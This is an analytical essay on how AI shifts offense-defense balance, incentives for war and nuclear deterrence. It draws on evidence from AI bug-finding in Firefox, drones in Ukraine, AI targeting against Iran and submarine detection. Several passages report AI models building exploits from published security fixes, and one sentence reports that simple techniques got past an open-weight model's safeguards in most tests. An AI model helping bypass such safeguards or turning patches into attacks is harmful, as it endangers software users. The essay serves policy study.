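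Mozilla then gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and better techniques for directing them and filtering their results.

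Mozilla believes this trend favors defenders. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that attackers could once spend months of skilled work finding a single flaw that the defender's tools had missed. If machines can find every flaw cheaply, attackers lose that advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts the same result at high levels of investment.

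But the evidence suggests that defenders are still far from finding nearly all the flaws in most software. When the Chinese company Zhipu tested its GLM-5.3 model on 269 software projects, it found 2,436 flaws, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also leaves out the time it takes for a fix to reach users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a defender's discovery can give attackers a flaw they had not found. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try to build attacks from Firefox's published fixes. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest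 attempt took 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published, so even Firefox still had serious flaws left to find.

If a software fix is public for a week before users receive it, an attacker who needs three weeks to exploit it is too late, but one who needs two days has five days to attack them. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which shortens the delay, and developers can also keep a fix private until it is ready to ship. These measures may not be enough to protect programs whose source code is secret. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows without the source code.

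Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser and failed, though they thought better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They made no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. In October 2026, so many critical flaws were disclosed that some people called it "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize, but expected the rise in reported flaws to level off eventually.

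On this evidence, AI seems to help defenders who can search their own code and update quickly, and to harm those who cannot. Many owners of military and industrial systems are probably in the second group, since they cannot update those systems every week as Mozilla does with its browser.

This is only distantly related to the chance of winning a war. Garfinkel and Dafoe stress that a balance between attack and defense exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. An army that can break into its enemy's computers still has to take the province. Strong cyber attacks might even help a country defend its territory, for example by disrupting an invader's supply system.

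### How long a lead in AI lasts

Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 appeared in August, about four months after Mythos Preview. It is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its parameters and run it. Like Mythos, it can build a complete attack on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

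The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The shorter figure comes from tests of specific skills, and the longer one from multi-step attacks on simulated networks. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests are a better guide to how the models compare with each other than to how they would perform against an alert opponent.

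Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates the gap at six to seven months, using an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI. The difference from AISI's estimate may just reflect different models and tests. Both estimates suggest that other countries, criminals and private citizens can download a model with a given level of cyber ability about half a year after a closed model first reaches that level.

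The figures also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because the leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese and most of the closed models ahead of them are American. The actual gap may be different, since laboratories in either country may have stronger unreleased models, and a government may get access to those first.

If the follower stays six months behind, the leader always has tools that the follower lacks, so even a six-month lead could be worth refusing a profitable deal for. The value of those tools depends on how many flaws are left to find. Suppose two countries use software with the same 100 flaws. When a country finds a flaw, it quietly fixes its own copies of the software and keeps the flaw for use against the other country. The number of flaws each can find doubles every six months until it reaches 100, and the follower is always six months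 behind.

| Month | Flaws the leader finds | Flaws the follower finds | Flaws the leader can use against the follower | Flaws the follower can use against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| 12 | 80 | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| 18 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The lead stays at six months until the follower catches up, but the leader's advantage in usable flaws rises from 10 to 40 before it disappears. Conversion therefore changes during this contest, unlike the fixed *s* in the earlier examples. The doubling rate is arbitrary, and the advantage might never reach zero because new software would keep adding flaws.

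The leader gets this advantage only if it keeps its discoveries secret. Mozilla's fixes reach Firefox users in every country, including China. A country that uses its lead to repair shared software makes both itself and its rival safer, but gives up a way to attack. The release of Mythos Preview to defenders was partly a choice of this kind, though a government could still have kept other flaws to itself.

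### Three ways AI could affect an unequal deal

AI could increase the advantage of attacking first. It could increase conversion, so that a lead in AI adds more to a state's chance of winning. It could also make governments less sure about either of these. The three changes affect an unequal deal differently, though people often call them all AI "favoring offense."

In the earlier example, each state holds half of a region worth 10, and a deal is worth 3 to state A and 1 to state B. With *s* at 0.1 and a war cost of 3, A would not attack after the deal, so B could sign it. Now suppose AI lets whichever state strikes first disable some of the other's defenses, adding 0.15 to its chance of winning. After the deal, A would win with probability 0.85 and could expect 8.5 − 3 = 5.5 from attacking. That is more than the 5 it already holds, so B should refuse the deal.

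The deal is dangerous here only because the advantage of striking first has halved the largest gap in gains that B can accept, from 3 to 1.5. If striking first added more than 0.3, either state could profit from attacking even without a deal. Refusing the deal would then improve B's odds in a war but would not prevent one. An agreement to keep forces away from the border, or better protection for military networks, would address this danger more directly than a fairer division of gains.

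Higher conversion multiplies the gap between the two states' gains. Doubling *s* to 0.2 would again lead B to refuse, but if each state gained 2, they would stay evenly matched however high conversion rose. Of the three changes, only this one makes the division of gains matter directly. The division matters most when the deal itself concerns AI, because extra computing power might increase A's lead over B, while extra income from selling furniture would do little for A's cyber forces.

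Greater uncertainty can block a deal even if the average danger stays the same. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.1. If A learns the true value before deciding whether to attack and B does not, A will attack half the time. B can expect 6 if A stays at peace and −1 if A attacks, for an average of 2.5, so B should refuse the deal. But if A knows no more than B, it must base its decision on the average of 0.1, and it stays at peace.

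The danger therefore comes mainly from what A knows and B does not. Tests of released models cannot show B what A's laboratories or armed forces have kept secret. Outside inspection might help, but a state that opened its systems to inspectors could reveal the flaws it planned to exploit.

Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. A zero-day exploit is useless if the victim has already fixed the flaw, and the attacker may not learn this until the war begins. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Fearon's older argument that a strong offense makes the results of war more variable, which may deter leaders who dislike risk. The argument applies better to a government that is content with what it has than to one that expects to lose its position anyway.

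### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics of this approach object that nobody can measure the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the theory as a collection of hypotheses about what happens when the balance varies. To test them, scholars need to know what the balance was in each case, but they have disagreed over whether it depends only on technology or also on geography and doctrine, and whether it describes single battles, whole wars or an entire period of history.

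The critics have good historical examples. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe point out that Napoleon's armies could live off the rich farmland of central Europe but not off the land in Russia, so in the same years France had a much greater advantage in attacking Prussia than in attacking Russia. A single figure for Europe would have been wrong for at least one of these two cases. In 1940, both France and Germany had tanks, but Germany put nearly all of them into independent divisions that could advance ahead of the infantry. Germany's victory might therefore reflect the skill of its commanders rather than an advantage for offense.

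The balance is even harder to measure because it can change with the level of spending. Lynn-Jones defines it as the ratio of attacker to defender spending that an attacker needs to win, such as $3 million for every $1 million the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes the same ratio would hold at any level of spending. In the table of invasions, an attacker facing 3 units needs slightly fewer than 3 to get 1 unit through, so a general might conclude that attacking is easy. But if the defender had 5 units, no attacker could get through.

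These objections count heavily against any claim that AI favors offense or defense in general, but less against narrower claims. Researchers can measure how much it costs to turn a published fix into an attack, how long users wait for the fix, and how often two searches find the same flaw. If most new searches found only flaws that defenders already knew about, that would be good evidence that defense was gaining in that kind of software. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a change in numbers may be easier to foresee than a change in tactics, which armies work out partly by trial and error in war.

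Such measurements would not reveal the chance of winning a war, but governments do not know that chance either. In the deal between A and B, the true value of *s* affects who would win, but A decides whether to attack based on what its leaders believe *s* to be. If *s* is really 0.1 and war costs 3, A has nothing to gain by attacking after the deal. But if A's leaders think *s* is 0.2, they will attack expecting 6, although the attack is really worth only 4. B has to plan for that mistake, so it should refuse the deal even if its own experts know the true value of *s*.

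A false belief about AI could therefore make states care more about relative gains even if AI changed nothing on the battlefield. The cult of the quick offensive before 1914, which Jervis described, lasted for decades because governments had few large wars in which to test it. Beliefs about cyber operations should be easier to correct, since attacks on companies and governments are frequent. But ordinary attacks provide little evidence of how well an opening strike on a rival's military networks would work, since a state would keep such a strike secret and might be able to use it only once.

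Leaders also form their views partly from public reports, and the same report can lead them to opposite conclusions. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought they could keep hostile actors from getting these AI abilities. An official who accepts that view might see less reason to refuse a deal in order to protect a lead that will soon disappear, while another might conclude that even a few months' lead is very valuable.

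## AI and the cost of conventional war

In the examples so far, the cost of war has been a single number, *c*. State A attacks once *c* falls below *Vs*Δ, the amount A's lead adds to its expected winnings. AI could lower some of the losses that make up *c* and raise others, so it is hard to predict whether *c* will rise or fall.

### Six kinds of loss

A war kills soldiers, uses up money and equipment, destroys property at home and interrupts trade. Leaders may face political punishment for starting one, and a small war can escalate into a larger one.

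Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, could take over some of the jobs in which soldiers die. But if the enemy also has these weapons, the soldiers who still have to go to the front will be in more danger than before.

Uncrewed weapons can also be much cheaper than crewed ones. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) cites a price of $2 million to $5 million for the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. That is less than the price of some missiles. However, the enemy can buy cheap weapons too. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), what matters is whether AI makes it cheaper to damage an adversary's most valuable assets. If a drone costing a few thousand dollars destroys a tank, the army that used the drone saves money, but its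 enemy loses a far more expensive weapon.

Long-range drones can let a defender strike the attacker's own cities, though AI may also help shoot the drones down. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) adds that data centers could become tempting targets, since destroying them alone might substantially harm a country.

The effect on trade is probably smaller, since lost trade made up only a small part of what Mayer and colleagues expected a war with China to cost the United States. As AI becomes more important to its economy, a country would have more to lose if it imports its advanced chips and less if it makes its own.

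Leaders may face less political punishment if fewer of their soldiers die or if AI makes it harder to tell who launched an attack, but more if a machine kills civilians. AI could also raise or lower the risk of escalation. Automated border defenses might start firing on each other by accident, but losing a drone may provoke less anger than losing a pilot. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike because the expected deaths seemed out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Between nuclear powers, the risk of escalation may outweigh all the other costs.

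### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far, because both armies have used cheap drones in enormous numbers. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told Reuters that his forces spend about $918 for each Russian soldier they kill, according to ForUA's *У ЗСУ назвали вартість знищення одного окупанта за допомогою дронів* (2026). They make up about 2.5 percent of Ukraine's military personnel, and he credits them with about a third of Russian losses over the previous year. By his count, they killed more than 50,900 Russian soldiers in the first five months of 2026. At $918 each, the total is about $47 million, which is very low even if it leaves out pay and training.

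Some of these drones rely heavily on AI. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the Hornet, a one-way attack drone that costs about $6,000 and can fly up to 150 kilometers. It uses AI to recognize targets, detect decoys and steer itself during the last part of its flight. Because the software runs on the drone, Russia cannot stop the Hornet by jamming a satellite link.

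These weapons have made the war far deadlier for Russia. CSIS estimates that Russia had suffered about 1.4 million casualties (killed, wounded and missing) by June 2026, including 400,000 to 450,000 deaths. Ukraine had suffered 525,000 to 625,000 casualties, including 125,000 to 150,000 deaths. By some estimates, drones cause more than 90 percent of Russian casualties.

Ukraine's defense ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties between January and October 25, 2026 to drones, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry checks drone strikes against video, and its figures for the first half of the year average about 30,000 a month. CSIS puts Russian casualties from all causes at 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, which roughly agrees, though the two sources may not be independent. Ukraine's General Staff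 reports much higher totals for the autumn, including a record 68,104 Russians killed and wounded in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. Ukraine has an interest in reporting high figures, but Russian losses would still be enormous if the true number were half as large.

Ukraine's own losses seem to have fallen. For much of the war, Russia suffered two or three casualties for each Ukrainian one, but CSIS thinks the ratio rose to nearly eight to one in the first half of 2026. Given CSIS's monthly figures for Russian casualties, that ratio implies about 4,000 Ukrainian casualties a month, compared with at least 10,000 at the old ratio. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in December that losses had fallen by a quarter in four months, even though his forces were attacking on two fronts, but he gave no totals (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine's military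 losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*).

The difference between the two armies comes mostly from which one has to move. Drones have created a "kill zone" about 20 to 40 kilometers wide around the front. Russia sends small groups of soldiers into it, while Ukraine usually keeps its infantry out. In their main offensives in the first half of 2026, both armies advanced only 50 to 90 meters a day, roughly the pace of the Battle of the Somme in 1916. In the opening phase of the invasion in 2022, advances had reached 3,000 to 7,000 meters a day. CSIS attributes the slowdown to mines, fortifications and artillery as well as drones, and some of the losses to poor Russian tactics.

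### Cheap weapons and an expensive war

The war is still expensive despite cheap weapons, because both sides use so many of them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 25, 2026* (2026) lists Russian losses of more than 620,000 drones, 12,507 tanks, and nearly 180,000 trucks and other vehicles. If each drone had cost as little as a Hornet, the lost drones alone would have cost Russia $3.7 billion. Christopher Cavoli, a retired American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, called scale the war's defining feature, according to Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, July 13–20, 2026* (2026).

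Russia's finance ministry expected the war to exceed its 2026 budget by at least 2 trillion rubles, or about $28 billion, according to Fortune (2026). One estimate, which UNITED24 Media quotes from Defense News, puts the total cost to Russia at about $90 million in "blood and treasure" for each square mile taken, more than any government would have chosen to pay for the land in 2022.

A government already at war cannot recover what it has spent, so it only has to compare the cost of another month with what it might gain by fighting on. Suppose state A has already lost 4 in a war over a region, and that the enemy's half is worth 5. If another month would cost 0.2 and improve the expected peace terms by 0.3, A should keep fighting. It might make the same choice every month for years, and end up losing far more than the region is worth.

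Russia seems to have behaved somewhat like this in late 2026. Its losses reached a record in October and kept mounting in November, during peace talks with Ukraine and the United States. According to a Ukrainian corps cited in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), Russian commanders had deadlines for taking ground and could not call off failing attacks. Moscow apparently wanted to show progress while it negotiated.

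Drones have probably made attrition easier for Ukraine to sustain. Ukraine has been short of infantry, and *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how machines were holding more and more of its front line by February 2026. Without drones, Ukraine might have had to give up ground or accept worse terms. Attrition has become harder for Russia to sustain, and in 2026 its monthly casualties probably exceeded its roughly 27,000 new recruits. Russia can continue because it has a large population and a war economy that is strained but still working, and because Putin is willing to accept the losses.

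Russia's costs at home have also risen. Ukrainian drones and missiles have struck Moscow and St. Petersburg and caused gasoline shortages in some areas. If other governments expect a neighbor they invade to strike back in the same way, the war in Ukraine should raise their estimate of *c*.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is closer to the kind of war that people worry AI will make easy. It began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications. Maven suggests targets and the weapons to use against them. After a strike, it can review the damage and produce a new list within minutes. Human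 officers are supposed to review every target.

Palantir's chief technology officer said that selecting a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, while one person did the equivalent work in two weeks in 2026 (Rudaw). That would cut the labor by a factor of at least 600. Palantir sells the system, Maven, so its figure deserves some caution, and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

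The war was still expensive. It cost more than $11 billion in the first six days (Noury 2026, *Price tag for Epic Fury tops $11 billion in first six days*), $29 billion by May (Korte 2026), and over $47 billion by late October (Stewart 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*). The October total includes $29 billion for replacing munitions but leaves out damage to American bases (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War*).

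The May figure works out to about $2.2 million for each of the 13,000 targets. AI reduced the labor of choosing targets, but that labor had never been a large part of the cost. AI may even have raised the total by finding targets faster, which let the military use up expensive missiles more quickly.

Few Americans died in the campaign compared with earlier wars. At least 42 American aircraft were lost or damaged, but 24 were uncrewed MQ-9A Reapers, according to Aeronautics Magazine. However, air power could spare the attacker's soldiers long before AI chose targets. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

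On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Klare reports that it is unclear whether AI played a role, and American officials blamed human error. But a system that produces targets faster than people can check them will make such errors more likely, and those errors may hurt leaders politically.

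The war did not end quickly despite its fast start. Fighting slowed during a ceasefire in April, but some strikes resumed within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*.

### Do autonomous weapons make wars easier to start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that as autonomous weapons replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's people die, so its leaders face less opposition at home. A strong state can then invade a weak one with less fear of a domestic backlash. Between states of similar strength, they expected more low-intensity conflicts, which could escalate. These risks would grow as the weapons improved, because better weapons would keep even more soldiers out of danger.

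*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had made much the same argument a year earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out a common reply, that machines could be more precise than frightened or angry soldiers and that faster weapons could shorten wars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues were willing to assume that autonomous weapons would not increase civilian casualties, but worried that they would lead to more wars. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

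Another reply is that the victim can hurt the invader in other ways. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected weak states that could no longer kill an invader's soldiers to turn to terrorism and assassination. They saw this as a further danger, but a government that foresaw such attacks would have a reason not to invade. A weaker state may also have plenty of cheap weapons of its own, as Ukraine shows.

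The argument also assumes that casualties restrain leaders, which is more plausible for democracies. Russia's government has continued its war despite more than 400,000 deaths, so fewer deaths might not have made it much more willing to fight.

Even in democracies, survey evidence is mixed. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke report experiments on Americans in which drones had "important but nuanced" effects on support for using force. Other research had found that people support military action more when it puts no soldiers at risk.

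*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) suggests that such results may overstate the effect. Leaders may choose drones because a mission would be especially dangerous for troops, so participants who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from those who read about a ground attack. The paper's three experiments tried to avoid this by leading participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or ground troops. Support for the attack then did not differ between drones and ground troops.

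This is a serious problem for the claim that drones make the public keener on war, but it leaves open how support changes once a war is under way. Support tends to decline as a war drags on and casualties rise. If machines prevent those casualties, a war might be no more popular at the start but lose support more slowly. That would make it easier to continue, much as cheap drones have made it easier for Ukraine to keep fighting.

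Walsh (2013) argued in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* that people expect precise weapons to avoid civilian harm and are less tolerant when an attack with them kills civilians. By this reasoning, a government that advertised its AI as highly accurate might lose more public support after a mistake like the one in Minab.

### Who gets the cheaper weapons

In the example of a deal worth 3 to A and 1 to B, A attacks only if war costs it less than 2. The table breaks an original cost of 3 into parts and shows how autonomous weapons might change them. The numbers are illustrative, and the table leaves out any effect on A's chance of winning.

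| Part of A's cost of war | Neither state has autonomous weapons | Only A has them | Both have them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' lives | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Money and equipment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Destruction at home | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Lost trade | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Political punishment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Risk of escalation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

If only A has the weapons, its cost of war drops just below 2, so B has to refuse the deal. If both have them, A loses fewer lives but more equipment, and suffers more damage at home. Its total cost is higher than before, so B can accept the deal. Selling B a few thousand drones might therefore do more to save the deal than dividing the gains more evenly.

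The weapons could also lower the cost of war for both states, for example if they mostly destroyed the other side's machines. If the cost falls from 3 to 1 for both, neither state can safely let the other get more than 1 ahead, so both have reason to worry about relative gains. If the cost falls only for A, B still cannot safely let A get more than 1 ahead, but A can let B get up to 3 ahead, because an attack would still cost B 3. The two could then agree on a deal worth 1 to A and 3 to B, which would be too dangerous for A if the cost had fallen for both.

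Lowering the cost of war for A alone also strengthens A's threats. In the earlier example, where war cost each state 1, B would give up at most 3 of its 5 to avoid fighting. If war still costs B 3, B can expect to end up with nothing if it fights, so A might be able to take everything without a war.

### The cost that leaders expect

Autonomous weapons can cause a war even when they raise its cost, because A has to decide whether to attack before it knows what that cost will be. Suppose A's leaders believe that only they have effective autonomous weapons. They expect the war to cost 1.9 and leave A with 5.1, slightly more than the 5 it already holds, so A attacks. If B turns out to have such weapons too, the war costs 3.4 and A ends up with 3.6.

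AI may make this mistake more likely, because its most visible successes come early. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. A leader who judged the campaign by its first week would have seen rapid progress for about $11 billion, less than a quarter of what it had cost by October. Russia also made rapid gains when it invaded Ukraine. According to CSIS, it seized about 115,000 square kilometers in less than five weeks, but Ukraine had retaken roughly 75,000 by November 2022.

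Governments can watch other countries' wars closely, and detailed estimates of losses in Ukraine are public. Leaders may still dismiss this evidence if they think Russia fought badly or expect their own AI to be much better.

### Force short of war

Cheap weapons may make small uses of force worthwhile long before they do the same for an invasion. A state gains less from a raid or from seizing a small island than from an invasion, so even a modest cost can deter it. A small reduction in that cost can therefore be enough to make the attack worthwhile.

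Suppose the full war would still cost A 3, so A would not gain from an invasion. But A could instead try to seize a strip of B's land worth 1. Its lead from the deal raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. With soldiers, the attempt would cost 0.8, so A would expect to lose. With drones, it would cost only 0.5, so A would expect to gain 0.1. Without the deal, A would expect to lose 0.1 even with drones.

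The attempt could also escalate to a full war, which would leave A with 4 instead of 5, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of escalation is below 10 percent. Drones may lower that chance if their loss provokes less anger, but an automated response from either side could raise it.

The United States has recently used limited force regularly against opponents who can do little in return. According to the Lead Inspector General's *Lead IG Report to the U.S. Congress* (2026), American forces struck at least 19 vessels that they suspected of links to designated terrorist organizations between April and June 2026, killing an estimated 56 people. In the previous quarter they struck 12 vessels and killed 40 people. These attacks show that a government may use force often when it expects few losses and little retaliation, but their targets were not rival states, and they do not show that AI lowered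 the cost of force.

One small seizure may not be a reason for B to refuse the deal, because B gains 1 from signing and can expect to lose 0.6 in land, leaving aside the cost of resisting. If A could make two such attempts, B's expected loss would be 1.2, and B should refuse even though an invasion would still cost A too much.

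## Nuclear deterrence and the limits of cheaper war

Between nuclear powers, the cost of an all-out war depends mostly on what the victim could destroy in return. Suppose state B has nuclear weapons and retaliation would cost state A 500, a hundred times what B's half of the region is worth. If *q* is the chance that an attack ends in retaliation, A's expected cost of war is

*c* + 500*q*

where *c* now covers only the conventional fighting. After the deal worth 3 to A and 1 to B, A would attack if its expected cost were below 2. With *q* at 1 percent, AI that cut the cost of the fighting from 3 to 1 would lower the total from 8 to 6, which is still three times the threshold. Even with the fighting at 1, any chance of retaliation above one in 500 would deter A. B can sign the unequal deal, and further savings on soldiers or drones would not change its choice.

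Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and mutual assured destruction in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, think nuclear weapons also limit what a richer state can demand. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but similarly little leverage. He argued that the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war usually wins such contests, regardless of which side is richer.

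This reasoning applies better to invasions than to small attacks. In the earlier example of a raid on a strip of land, drones gave A an expected profit of 0.1, so a one in 5,000 chance of retaliation would cancel it. But B may be unable to make even that threat believable, because using nuclear weapons over a strip of land could lead to its own destruction. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists several recent attacks on nuclear-armed states. Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, including some connected with its nuclear forces. Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and India and Pakistan struck far across each other's borders in May 2025. So a stronger state keeps some leverage short of war even against a nuclear-armed rival.

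### How certain an attacker would have to be

The argument assumes that B has a *secure second strike*, meaning nuclear forces that would survive a first attack and could retaliate. The United States has missiles in silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker could try to destroy B's weapons before launch, shoot down its missiles in flight, or block its launch orders.

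*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the point at which a first strike breaks even:

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* = 0

Here *π* (pi) is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, *V* is the prize, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. The attacker expects to gain from the strike only if *π* is greater than (*D* + *I*)/(*D* + *V*). The table applies this condition to a prize of 5, the value of B's half of the region.

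| Damage from retaliation | Certainty A needs if the attack costs 3 | Certainty A needs if the attack costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 50 | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.96% | 99.92% |

A cheaper attack greatly reduces how certain A must be of disarming B if retaliation would cost only as much as the prize is worth. If retaliation would cost a hundred times as much, the same saving lowers the required certainty by less than half a percentage point. At that cost, even if an AI system raised A's chance of disarming B from zero to 90 percent, A would lose heavily on average by attacking.

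### Submarines

Missile submarines are probably the hardest nuclear weapons to find. In the best case for an attacker, AI would combine faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, disturbances that steel hulls cause in the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar images of surface wakes. Underwater drones could extend the search. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, expects that submarines will no longer be able to move unseen, and Asia Times reports that he thinks this could happen in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that an AI detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, responded that this kind of detection would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds.

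Physical obstacles make submarines very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot easily communicate without revealing their position. An enemy could also sabotage sensors in contested waters.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only one use of AI improves detection, processing signals from passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez considers that improvement evolutionary and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent. Warming water may also help submarines hide. *Climate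 Change and Military Power* (2024) found that it is shortening the range at which sonar can detect them in most of the areas studied.

Geography protects some countries' missile submarines better than others'. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting them would require enormous spending with a very uncertain result. The US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, because they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Russia and China now generally keep their missile submarines closer to home, where their own sensors can help protect them.

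Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could lead in fielding new undersea systems over the next 10 to 15 years, and that underwater drones could be a growing challenge in narrow areas such as the Taiwan Strait. This challenge matters a great deal for a war over Taiwan, but less for American missile submarines, which can stay in the open ocean.

Submarines can also use cheap countermeasures, such as decoys that play recordings of a submarine's noise. And an attacker would need to find every submarine at about the same time, since any one it missed might carry as many as 200 warheads.

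### Mobile launchers

AI looks more useful for finding missiles carried on trucks. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training an image-recognition system are easy to find. Unclassified studies usually assume that an attacker would use nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. If AI narrowed that area, the attacker could target many more launchers with the same number of warheads.

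Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes RAND, an American research organization, as concluding that even modest improvements in combining data on enemy missiles might make a state feel much less secure. Chinese military researchers now worry that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, described by Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*.

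Suppose B has 100 launchers, and A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, A has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average one survives. To reach the 99.2 percent certainty in the table, A would need a 99.992 percent chance against each launcher. It would have to destroy them deep inside enemy territory, within minutes or hours, while also attacking B's submarines and silos.

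B can make the task harder without advanced technology of its own. It can hang netting over roads, drive its launchers faster, or build decoys. Three decoys for each real launcher would leave A with 400 targets unless it could tell them apart. In a crisis, B could also attack the satellites watching its launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may help with deception too, acting as a "fog of war machine." AI could help either hiders or finders more, and the competition between them is one of four that Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) use to assess its effect on war.

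### Missile defense

A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch from another continent, predict the missiles' paths and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the predictions and help distinguish warheads from decoys, and might lead to lighter, more agile interceptors. But the software would need reliable data on enemy decoys, and a rival that knows others are watching its missile tests can stage them to mislead. Decoys are also usually much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

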